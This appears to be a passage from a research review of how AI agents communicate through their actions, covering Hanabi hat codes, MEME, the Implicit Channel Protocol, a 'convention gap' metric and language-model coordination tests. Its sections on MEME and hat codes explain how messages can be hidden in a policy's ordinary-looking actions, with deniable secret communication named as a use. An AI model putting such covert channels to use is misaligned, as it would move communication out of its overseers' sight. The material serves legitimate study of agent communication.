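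The second strategy uses the numbers to identify cards. For each hand, the players pick the card that public information makes most likely to be playable, and sort its possible identities into eight groups. If there are 16 possibilities and the team no longer needs three of them, those three form one group, six others get a group each, and the last seven share the remaining group. The hint gives the number of the group, so it often identifies the card exactly, and a second hint always identifies any card the team still needs. This strategy averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in 76 per cent of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87.

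A later program called WTFWThat adapted the second strategy to other team sizes. It averages 24.83 with four players but only 19.45 with two. Hu and Foerster attribute the lower two-player score to the smaller choice of actions. A two-player team also has no second listener to benefit from the same hint.

### Messages in a policy's spare randomness

A hint in Hanabi has little purpose except to inform, so a player loses little by choosing it to fit a code. Most actions have other work to do. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to fit a code around that work. A sender receives a message unrelated to the task and then plays a single-player game, such as Pong. A receiver sees every state and action and guesses the message. The two share the payoff

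R + ζ · 1[the guess is correct],

where R is the reward from the game and ζ is the value of getting the message across.

In their smallest example, the sender has two equally likely messages and makes one move. Actions A, B and C earn 4, 3 and 0, and a correct guess by the receiver earns ζ. If the sender always chooses A, the receiver can guess correctly only half the time, so the average total is 4 + ζ/2. Choosing A for one message and B for the other averages 3.5 + ζ, which is better if ζ is above 1. Agents that learn independently may never find this code, however large ζ is, because they can get stuck with a sender that always chooses A and a receiver that ignores the sender's action.

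MEME, the method Sokota and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by separating the task from the code. It first trains a policy for the game alone, with a bonus of α times the entropy of the agent's choices. In the one-move game, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the action's reward. If α is about 1.44, the three probabilities are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 1, or 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the average reward is 3.52.

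The policy now contains randomness that the game does not need, and the second step ties it to the message. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose rows add up to the probabilities of the messages and whose columns add up to those of the actions. Many tables meet this condition. The information that the action gives about the message is

I(M; A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A).

The first two terms are fixed, so the table with the lowest joint entropy, H(M, A), conveys the most. This is the minimum-entropy coupling.

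| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Message 2 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1 |

A sender with message 1 always chooses A. With message 2, it chooses A 28 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 8 per cent. A receiver that sees B or C knows the message is 2, and one that sees A gives message 1 a 78 per cent probability. Overall, the receiver guesses correctly 86 per cent of the time, and the action carries about 0.52 bits of information about the message. In a longer game, both sides update the message probabilities after each action and compute a new coupling for the next, so the receiver becomes steadily more certain of the message.

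The bottom row is the original policy, so the coupling leaves the average reward at 3.52. But as Sokota and colleagues point out, the actions keep their original probabilities only on average over the messages. Someone who watched the sender repeat message 1 would see only A. The original policy's randomness also already lowers the average reward, since a policy chosen only to maximize reward would earn 4.

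In a game this small, a person can write a better code by hand. Using A for one message and B for the other earns 3.5 and never fails. The coupling becomes useful when there are too many messages and situations to write a code by hand.

The experiments support this. In the first, the sender had to cross a 4 × 4 grid from corner to corner within eight moves. Only 20 routes take the minimum six moves, so a sender with more than 20 possible messages must sometimes use the two spare moves. The comparison agent learned its code by reinforcement learning, and its receiver always drew the best possible inference. Both methods did well with 8 or 32 messages. With 128, the comparison agent conveyed the message only slightly more than half the time, while MEME remained optimal or close to it.

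The other two experiments sent black-and-white images through the movements of a player in Pong (22 × 22 pixels, more than 10¹⁴⁵ possible images) and a cart balancing a pole (16 × 16 pixels, more than 10⁷⁷). Each game has only two actions, and neither is redundant. The program split each image into blocks and, at every step, sent information about the block the receiver was least sure of. Without noise, the receiver recovered every pixel, and the sender's game score was at or near the maximum.

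When the environment sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one, the cart kept balancing the pole, but the image had errors. In Pong, the image stayed perfect but the sender began to lose points, though it still won about 80 per cent of games with 5 per cent noise.

Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is computationally hard in general, so MEME uses fast approximations. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) develops a newer approximation, and *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) covers the case where the sender learns the message only through a limited link.

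### The price of a bit

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) show how much reward a sender must give up to convey a given amount of information in tasks that go on indefinitely. Their receiver sees only the states that follow the sender's actions, as a person might see where a robot ends up without seeing its commands, so chance events in the environment act as noise. They prove that the highest reliable rate of information at each level of average reward is the solution to a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. They also prove that the curve relating the two is concave, so the first small reduction in reward adds the most information.

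The game with rewards of 4, 3 and 0 shows the shape of this curve. If the sender plays it repeatedly and the receiver can always tell which action the sender took, the most information a move can carry is the entropy of the sender's policy.

| Average reward | Most information per move |
|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0 bits |
| 3.79 | 0.75 bits |
| 3.52 | 1.12 bits |
| 2.33 | 1.58 bits |

Giving up the first 0.21 of reward buys 0.75 bits, and giving up the next 0.27 buys only 0.37 more.

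These limits assume very long messages. For practical lengths, Wu and colleagues trained two neural networks, one to turn a message into actions and one to read it from the states. In a game of catching a ball, the sender's reward fell by about 10 per cent, from 1.66 to 1.5, when it sent one bit every five moves without error. If the receiver could tolerate one wrong bit in 10,000, the reward at the same rate was 1.6. In a noisy environment, the sender had to send fewer bits per move to be equally reliable. When the researchers required the highest reward in another game, the sender behaved identically whatever the message was, so the receiver got half the bits wrong.

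### Giving agents a map from messages to actions

MEME's designers choose the messages in advance, but agents in a cooperative task also have to work out what is worth communicating. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, has agents learn this. Its method, the Implicit Channel Protocol, applies to tasks with what the paper calls scouting actions. These mainly reveal information, and they either leave the state of the task unchanged or always change it in the same way. Hints in Hanabi qualify because each one uses up one token, whatever information it gives.

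The protocol replaces the scouting actions an agent can choose from with a single option, "send information". An agent that takes this option also picks a message, and a map that all the agents share turns the message into a scouting action. The others see the action and use the same map to recover the message. They also see whatever the action reveals about the task, so a hint still conveys its literal content.

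The researchers supplied the map in two ways:

- **Random map.** Before training, the program randomly assigns one message to each scouting action. The agents then learn what to use the messages for. The receiver's errors flow back to the sender as in differentiable inter-agent learning, with a sampling technique that lets gradients pass through a choice among many symbols.
- **Delayed map.** The agents first train with a real message channel. The designers then take the channel away, assign its messages to scouting actions and let the agents adjust.

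A random map contains no meanings, and any other assignment would work as a starting point. The map mainly helps with training, because a partner receives the message as a separate input, which lets a gradient bypass the environment that would otherwise block it.

In Guessing Numbers, one of the paper's two new games, three agents each have a digit that only the other two can see. Each digit is drawn with seven segments, as on a calculator. On a turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or reveals whether one segment of a partner's digit is on or off. A correct guess adds 10 to the reward and a hint subtracts 0.1. Agents with the random map finished in 8.63 moves on average, against about 12.4 for agents trained without a map. Three of these moves are guesses, so agents with the map used about 5.6 hints instead of about 9.4.

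The agents were still far from the best code. With 14 possible hints, ten can stand for the digits 0 to 9, so an agent can announce the last digit of the sum of its partners' digits with one hint. Both partners can then work out their own digits. One of them uses a second hint to tell the first agent its digit, and all three guess correctly, for a total of five moves. The random map allowed this code, but the agents did not learn it.

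In the other new game, Revealing Goals, four agents search a 5 × 5 grid for target squares that only their partners can see. At each step, an agent can move or reveal a neighbouring square. Agents with the random map scored 2.17 times as much as those without one.

### What the Hanabi score compares

The paper's best-known result is an average of 24.91 points in four-player Hanabi, against 23.81 for SAD, which the paper describes as the best available learning algorithm. The two methods differ in what the agents agree on beforehand. The 24.91 comes from a version with a delayed map that also uses the adding rule from the hats strategy. The researchers first trained a player that could see its own cards, and used it to sort situations into groups, one for each message. When giving a hint, an agent works out a message for every partner, adds the messages up and sends the remainder. SAD had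 no map or adding rule, so it had to find any code by itself.

| Four-player Hanabi | Average score | Perfect games | Code supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, average of 13 runs | 23.27 | 29% | None |
| SAD, best of 13 runs | 23.81 | 41% | None |
| Implicit Channel Protocol, best run | 24.91 | 91% | Map and adding rule |
| WTFWThat | 24.83 | 87% | Complete code, written by hand |
| WTFWThat, later version | 24.94 | 95% | Complete code, written by hand |

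The last two rows are the more useful comparison. A program that learned nothing scored about as well as the Implicit Channel Protocol, and its later version scored slightly better. The adding rule alone would therefore be expected to produce nearly all of the 1.1-point gain over SAD. SAD was also not the strongest starting point, since adding search during play had raised its score to 24.49 by 2020. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use a hat code without anyone telling them what the messages should mean, which Cox and colleagues' players could not do, but not that they are better than SAD at inventing a code. Testing that would require giving SAD the same map and adding rule, and the paper does not report such an experiment.

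The literal content of the hints still made some difference. The researchers took the trained agents, shuffled which hint stood for which message in six different ways, and let the agents adapt without changing when they sent each message. Some of the shuffled versions scored higher, presumably because the new code's hints happened to reveal more useful facts.

### Who can read the code

With a hat code, players get more information from each hint than with any convention people normally use. FireFlower, whose conventions resemble those of human players, averages 21.78 points with four players, about three fewer than WTFWThat. But nobody without the code can follow the play. When Ann tells Cal which of his cards are 4s and Ben responds by playing his newest card, an onlooker who knows only the rules can see that the hint is true but not why Ben played that card.

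Watching more games would help less than usual in working out a hat code. David Wu could work out several of BAD's conventions because a "red" hint was usually followed by the same response, but hints in a hat code have no such regularity. What Ben learns from Ann's hint depends on Cal's hand, so comparing her hints with Ben's cards alone would miss the communication, as it would with parity codes.

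MEME goes further because it can hide the existence of a message as well as its content. To an observer who does not know the messages, the sender's actions occur with the same frequencies as in ordinary play under its policy. Sokota and colleagues suggest using this for secret communication, since the sender could deny having sent anything. The denial is convincing only if the policy seems plausible, though. An observer who expected the sender to play as well as possible might wonder why it sometimes chose an action worth 3 when one worth 4 was available.

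These messages are easier to read for anyone who has the code book. MEME's receiver can reconstruct an entire image using the sender's policy and the procedure for computing couplings. A researcher who had both could do the same, without having to infer the code from behaviour as with the light-switch codes. The Implicit Channel Protocol's code book only partly explains its messages. A researcher can use its map to see that a certain hint carries, say, message 5, but the agents learned when to send message 5 and how to respond to it, so the researcher would still have to study their behaviour to find out what it means.

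These codes are also useless with new partners who don't know the same codebook, and zero-shot coordination rules out agreeing on one in advance.

### Does a supplied map still count as emergence?

Researchers usually call communication emergent if the agents develop the code themselves. The paper on the Implicit Channel Protocol argues that its agents do this, and contrasts them with people who play Hanabi using the H-Group conventions, an elaborate published system. Those players learn existing rules, whereas the agents work out during training what to tell each other. The paper calls the result a "learned convention".

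The description fits the meanings of the messages but not the channel. The prisoners in the first switch riddle had to discover that flipping a switch could inform anyone. Here the designers tell the agents which actions carry messages, guarantee that everyone decodes them in the same way and, in the best Hanabi version, specify how to pack several messages into one hint. An early version of the paper was titled *Learning to Construct Implicit Communication Channel* (2024). The published title, which refers to communicating "through" such channels, is more accurate because the agents do not construct the channel.

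MEME is a clearer case of a designed code. Its agents learn only to play the game, and an algorithm supplies the code, so the code does not emerge from interaction between sender and receiver. It may still be a convention, since designers installing the same code in both agents is close to what Lewis called explicit agreement.

The Implicit Channel Protocol also requires a task with actions that agents can spare for messages. If every action affects the task, as with the movements of Quinn's robots, the agents would first have to find out which actions could also serve as signals. The paper leaves that to future work.

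## 2026: measuring what learned conventions say

Agents that learn their own conventions don't provide a list of what their hints mean. David Wu deciphered some of BAD's hints game by game, and Hu and colleagues measured how much off-belief agents knew about the cards they played. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) also considers whether each play succeeds. It compares how often a player's cards fail with how often they should fail based on the literal content of the hints. This requires only the record of a game, so it works for people as well as programs.

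### Predicted and observed failures

For every card that someone plays in Hanabi, Fukushima and colleagues calculate the probability of failure for a player who sees the partner's hand, the stacks and the discards, and who takes each hint literally. For N plays, the convention gap is

gap = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N − (number of failures)/N,

where pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i. If five plays have probabilities of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, two of them should fail on average. If only one does, the gap is 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points.

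The paper works through the calculation for one card. Hints have shown that it is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Fits a stack? |
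|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The card is equally likely to be any of the eight unseen copies. Three of them fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

This simple count works here because no hint applies to the player's other cards, but usually some hints do. If hints identify another card in the hand as the last unseen red 2, for example, this one cannot be a red 2. The program therefore goes through every combination of cards the hand could hold and weights each by the number of ways the deck could have produced it.

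### When the gap is zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content that those choices reveal.
3. The player acts only on the moves and cards that he or she has seen.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Consider every order of the deck that fits what the player has seen. The probability of each is proportional to

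P(deck) × P(partner's choices | deck) × P(player's choices | deck).

Each condition makes one of these factors the same for every deck that fits. All those decks therefore remain equally likely, as the literal calculation assumes. The literal probability is then the true chance of failure given everything the player has seen, and predicted and observed failures match on average. This holds however the player chooses cards, since the calculation also predicts the additional failures of a reckless player.

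The second condition is strict. It holds for a partner who picks one of the player's five cards at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. The chance that this partner says "red" is k/10, where k is the number of red cards in the hand. The player already learns k from the hint, so the partner's choice of "red" gives no further information about the hand.

A partner who picks at random from all the legal hints breaks the condition. If the five cards all differ in colour and rank, there are ten legal hints, and the partner says "red" with probability 1/10. If the hand has only two colours and two ranks, there are four legal hints, and the probability rises to 1/4. Hearing "red" is therefore slight evidence for a less varied hand. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points, while partners who met all three conditions produced a gap of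 −0.01 points over about two million plays.

### What a gap leaves open

If the shuffle is fair and the players have no outside information, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in ways that the literal content does not capture. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of positive signalling but not of positive listening. It also does not show that the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards, since those facts are the most useful, produces a gap too.

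Fukushima and colleagues showed this with a rule-based program called IGGI, which gives such hints. When its partner always played the newest card that the latest hint pointed to, the partner's gap was 15.5 points. When its partner instead played the card with the lowest literal failure probability, and only if that probability was at most 35 per cent, the gap was 1.2 points. IGGI followed the same rules both times, so the size of a gap does not measure how much information the hints contain.

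A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the hints contain nothing extra. An agent that plays only cards that are certain to fit never fails and has no predicted failures, whatever its partner's hints convey. The researchers encountered this problem when they paired the language model GPT-5.4 with a version of a rule-based program called Full. In 96 per cent of its plays, the model chose a card that was certain to fit, so its gap of 1.3 points is almost no evidence about how it interpreted Full's hints. Full took more risks, and its gap of 24.7 points suggests that the model's hints depended on Full's cards in ways beyond the hints' literal content.

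Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. A level 1 off-belief agent playing with a level 5 partner had an overall gap of 0.1 points, but a gap of −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to. A partner who hints at playable cards first tends to leave unplayable ones unhinted, so the unhinted cards failed more often than the literal calculation predicts.

### People and programs on one scale

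For games between people, Fukushima and colleagues took the 1,500 most recent two-player games listed on the website Hanab Live on 21 February 2026. After they removed unfinished games and suspected bots, 425 games remained. The games between people and AI partners came from a 2017 study by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba. The researchers simulated the rest, using seven rule-based programs and the released off-belief agents. (The released set includes a fifth level, which Hu and colleagues' paper does not report.)

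| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
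| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 5 agents took three times the literal risk of level 1 agents and failed less than half as often. This is consistent with each level inferring more from its partner's choices than the level below. Level 1 agents still show a small gap between literal risk and failure rate even though they were trained to interpret past actions literally, probably because their partners choose which facts to share. These figures come from one trained agent per level.

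The result for the rule-based programs mostly reflects cautious play. Four of the seven played only cards that were certain to fit, and such cards made up 82 per cent of the group's plays.

A large gap also does not mean better play. The human pairs had a larger gap than the level 5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.5 points a game compared with about 24.

The human groups are hard to compare directly because they played on different sites and differed in experience. The games with AI partners allow a fairer test because the original study randomly assigned one of three programs to each game.

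| AI partner | How it chooses hints | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | To add facts the person lacks | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Intentional | By the action it aims to bring about | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Full | As Intentional does, and it also treats the person's hints as instructions | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |

People took similar literal risks with all three programs but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Two participants supplied over half of the plays, but the pattern does not depend on them. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Outer and Full had a larger gap with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but only 44 per cent of the cards they pointed to were playable, against 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional.

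Some evidence also suggests that people were listening. In the human pairs, the cards people chose failed 5.3 per cent of the time, while the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns. With Outer, the figures were almost the same, at 34.4 and 35.8 per cent. This comparison is only descriptive, because nobody changed a hint to see how the player reacted.

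### Sorting plays by situation

A single average does not show which conventions produce the gap. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, broke it down by situation. They described each play by six features:

- what the partner had just done
- how the latest hint related to the stacks
- which hints had pointed to the card, in order
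- how long ago the last of them came
- whether the card was the newest in the hand
- how many hint tokens were left

The program made a category of each combination of these features that was common enough, and merged rarer ones. It defined the categories on half of the games and measured the gaps on the other half, so that a chance pattern in the first half could not also count as evidence of a gap.

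Three quarters of the gap at level 5 came from plays in which the partner named a card's colour and the player immediately played that card. A colour hint does not give the rank, so these plays should have failed 41 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent did. Their share of all plays rose from 18 per cent at level 1 to 40 per cent at level 5, and their gap rose from 1 point to 40. The agents had in effect learned that a colour hint means "this card is playable". The hint kept this meaning even when the player did something else first. Cards held for a while after a colour hint had a gap of 62 points, the largest of any category at level 5.

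A colour hint has this meaning only when both partners use it that way. Level 1 agents choose hints for the facts in them. When a level 5 agent immediately played a card after a level 1 agent's colour hint, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time. Pairs of one level 1 and one level 5 agent averaged 19.3 points, compared with 21.1 for two level 1 agents.

Fukushima and Puphal compared people with agents on 21 categories that were common enough in the human games and at every level. In 11 of these, people had a larger gap than agents at any level. In the other ten, which the researchers treat as shared conventions, people and agents differed by an average of 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 was another 2.4 points closer to people, but the 95 per cent interval for this improvement is −0.6 to 3.5, so it may be due to chance.

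People match level 2 about as well as level 5 here because the main shared convention is already in place at level 2. When players immediately played their newest card after a colour hint, the gaps were 47 to 55 points for level 2 agents, depending on the exact category, and 51 to 52 points for people. Later levels added almost nothing to the agents' gaps.

This is weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears. The researchers had removed every category in which people exceeded all levels, which left these ten. Some of the ten also cover cards that hints had fully identified, for which the gap is always zero.

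### Hints that point to a different card

People and agents differed most when a player responded to a hint by playing a card the hint had not pointed to. After a colour hint, the gap on such plays was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. People also made these plays about nine times as often. In the 193 clearest cases, no hint had ever pointed to the card. Based on the hints' literal content, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did.

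These plays fit the finesse, which the players could have learned from the published conventions of the H-Group, a club founded in 2016 that plays on Hanab Live. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint to play a card means that the card is playable now or that the team holds the cards that must come before it. The players look for those cards first among the ones already hinted, and then play their other cards from left to right.

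In a two-player game, both cards are in the same hand. Suppose Ben knows that one of his cards is a 3, and the red stack has reached 1. Ann says "red" and points to that card, so Ben knows that it is a red 3, which he cannot play yet. If no hinted card could be the red 2, he concludes that his leftmost unhinted card is the red 2 and plays it.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop such a hint. Each level builds on the behavior of the level below, and agents at the lower levels rarely respond to a hint about one card by playing another. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training method.

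The human results come from people who learned a published system, so they cannot show how ordinary players communicate. Even near-strangers had a gap of 22 points, presumably because they had studied the same conventions. A second collection of 1,858 games showed almost the same pattern across categories (a correlation of 0.97), but it came from the same website and community. In the 2017 games with AI partners, people who played cards that no hint had pointed to failed 84 per cent of the time, worse than the 72 per cent predicted from the hints' literal content.

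Programs that imitate people may miss the finesse too. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to copy human moves from 1,700 games. It reproduced the main colour convention, with a gap of 60 points, but its gap was −6 points after colour hints that pointed to another card. Such plays were rare in the training games, and more data might help. An agent that scores well with an imitation of human players, such as Clone Bot, may still be unable to follow the rarer human conventions.

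### Blocking a convention

A large gap shows that players take risks that pay off, but the team might do just as well without those risks. Fukushima and Puphal therefore blocked level 5 agents from making certain plays. An agent about to make one of these plays took its next-best action instead. They ran 1,000 games with and without each block, using the same decks.

The researchers first stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, and the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents often waited a turn and then played the card, so the hint kept its meaning and the team lost only time. When the researchers barred agents from ever playing a card they knew only by its colour, the score fell by 5.8 points and the gap shrank from about 21 points to 3.5.

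Blocking any frequent play will disrupt a game, whether or not the play involves a convention, so the researchers also blocked plays at random, at the same rates as the targeted blocks. They then tested the eight categories that contributed most to the gap.

| Plays blocked | Change in score | Change beyond that from random blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest category | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| Second-largest category | −0.36 | −0.09 |
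| All eight, one at a time, with the changes added up | −0.77 | +0.07 |
| All eight together | −1.84 | −0.81 |

The largest category made up an eighth of all plays and had a gap of 57 points, yet blocking it did little more damage than blocking as many plays at random. Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Fukushima and Puphal explain this by rerouting, in which agents that cannot use a convention in one situation use it in another. Blocking several situations at once leaves fewer substitutes. Even then, delayed plays of cards the agents knew only by colour rose from 1.5 per cent of plays to 16 per cent, and these still had a gap of 53 points.

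The right-hand column is less certain for the joint block, which stopped more plays than any of the random blocks, so the researchers had to extrapolate. The column's sum for the separate blocks is positive because agents seemed to do better without one category. When the researchers repeated the test with new decks, that apparent benefit was smaller and the score itself did not rise. Either way, the separate blocks did almost no harm beyond ordinary disruption, while the joint block probably did some. The agents had no chance to retrain, and might have lost less if they had.

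The experiment gives researchers trying to interpret trained systems a reason not to rank conventions by how often they appear or how strongly they affect behaviour. A convention may contribute a lot to the gap and still be easy to replace. To test its importance, researchers must block both the convention and its likely substitutes, then compare the loss with the loss from random blocks applied equally often.

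### Finding a convention without a dictionary

The six features that defined the categories do not include a list of conventions, yet the sorting identified the situation in which the H-Group's written system prescribes a finesse. The level 5 agents have no written system, but the same procedure identified their main convention, and the blocking experiment then tested how much they depended on it. The wording "this card is playable" is the researchers' interpretation, but the games show where the agents acted on it and how often they were right.

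The same subtraction would work for the three prisoners and their light switch. Suppose a prisoner enters the room for the first time on day 3. The other two prisoners are equally likely to have filled the first two days in any combination, so the chance that both have visited is one half. Taken literally, the light doesn't change that chance, so announcing that everyone has visited should fail half the time. Under the code that the agents learned, a newcomer who finds the light on makes the announcement and is always right, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

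The method could also detect a hat code, because it measures only whether risky plays succeed, without matching particular hints to particular cards.

Both examples rely on rules that give the exact chance of failure when an action carries only its literal content, and on decisions that clearly succeed or fail. In Hanabi, the researchers scored only the cards people played, so a hint that warned a partner not to discard a valuable card would not count directly. For robots that signal by moving, no rule specifies what a movement literally means. Fukushima and colleagues expect their method to work on such tasks only with approximate predictions, and an error in those predictions could be mistaken for a convention.

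## 2026: language-model agents with a light bulb or a shared store

An agent that learns only by reinforcement starts with numbered actions. Until training attaches rewards to them, turning a light on differs from leaving it off only by its number. A language model reads the rules of a game in words, and it has already learned from text that people associate "on" with 1, "yes" and warnings, and that "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet. Two models from different companies could use such associations to settle on a code without ever training together, much as Schelling's respondents settled on Grand Central Station. Strict zero-shot coordination does not let agents rely on such shared names.

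### Two natural conventions for one light

Hayler and colleagues tried this with Cat and Dog, where Alice can signal the animal with a light bulb or remove the wall for a safe total of 5. The models played from a written description, with no training on the game. The researchers explained cross-play in the instructions and asked the models to aim for a high score in it. Scores across models were still well below 5.

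In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither convention was better, but it matched turning the light on with the first option, cat, as the usual choice. GPT-5.2 treated a deliberately turned-on light as a warning and called "light on = dog" the natural convention. It guessed "dog", and the team lost 10. Its reasoning did not mention the option of declining to guess.

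When Hayler and colleagues asked each model for the same move 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it even if he knew Alice's habits. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy for strangers. As Alice, they removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess when they could see only the light.

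The wording of the game also changed how models played, though the rewards stayed the same. Renaming the two signals "red light" and "blue light" made the GPT models remove the wall more often, perhaps because neither colour suggested an animal as readily as "on" had. But the same change made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think remove the wall less often, which this explanation does not account for.

A model might share its associations with a copy of itself. To test this, Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It turned the light on for both animals instead, so it gave up the safe option and the light still didn't show which animal was there. The three prisoners were also copies of one network, but they had trained on their task together.

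### When names help and when they mislead

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that played both roles. A program's Alice can play with its own Bob, with a Bob from another program by the same model, or with a Bob written by a different model. The table includes the two-card game that researchers had used to test BAD, and a version with altered rewards in which both ways of signalling the first player's card earn 10.

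| Game | Safe option | Own partner | Same model, another program | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Two cards, both codes equally good | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Two cards, original rewards | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order. In Cat and Dog, "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but the models ordered the light's positions differently. Some put "on" first and paired it with the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which pairs "off" with the cat. A German description would add to the confusion, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

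In the altered two-card game, the actions are A, B and C and the cards are 1 and 2. Nearly every program that signalled used A for card 1 and C for card 2. This earned more than the safe option's 8, the most that a method ignoring names could guarantee. Under the original rewards, the same pairing earns less than the other code. Some programs chose their code by the names and others by the rewards, so the average fell below the safe option. Shared names therefore helped only when they all matched the same code and no other code earned more.

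### Newer models and longer reasoning

Two small models did worse in Cat and Dog when they reasoned more. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast also did worse above the low setting. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made these models more likely to imagine an arbitrary convention and assume that their partner shared it.

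The larger models moved the other way, by very different amounts. The table shows how often each one removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, but removed the wall far less often. Gemini changed in the opposite way. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light, but in a later set of games, every game with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice earned exactly 5, the score for removing the wall and naming the animal. That set paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with one another. The 12 pairings of different models averaged 2.9, but five games per pairing is too few to rank the pairings.

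### Agreeing on principles instead of a code

Independent developers could still agree on how their agents should reason. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles that any developer could add to a prompt. An agent following them checks whether a signalling convention could be swapped for an equivalent one, and avoids the action if so. With these principles, all 16 pairings of the four models, including each model with itself, earned 5 in every game. Prompts with worked examples of good coordination in three other games were less reliable, with some pairings averaging 7 and others −1.

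Like off-belief learning, the principles require agents to agree on a method rather than a code. They also have the same drawback, which appeared in a ten-round version of the game that used coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both averaged exactly 50, the score for choosing the safe option in every round.

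The models could therefore build a code during play by watching what worked, which off-belief agents cannot do. They could do this even without helpful names. In a harder version, Alice pressed a button labelled "apple" or "banana" and Bob saw a square or a circle. The pairing of buttons with shapes was random, fixed for all ten rounds, and unknown to both players. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 82.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0.

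### Picking the same thing is easier than pairing two things

Language models often coordinate well when the task is to choose what stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Two players choose from the same list and score only if they choose the same item. When told to coordinate, models from different families did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

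The failures were often cultural. People trying to match a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to choose as somebody from Nottingham would, they picked Saturday night almost every time. People chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, but the models tended to pick whichever place was listed first. More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

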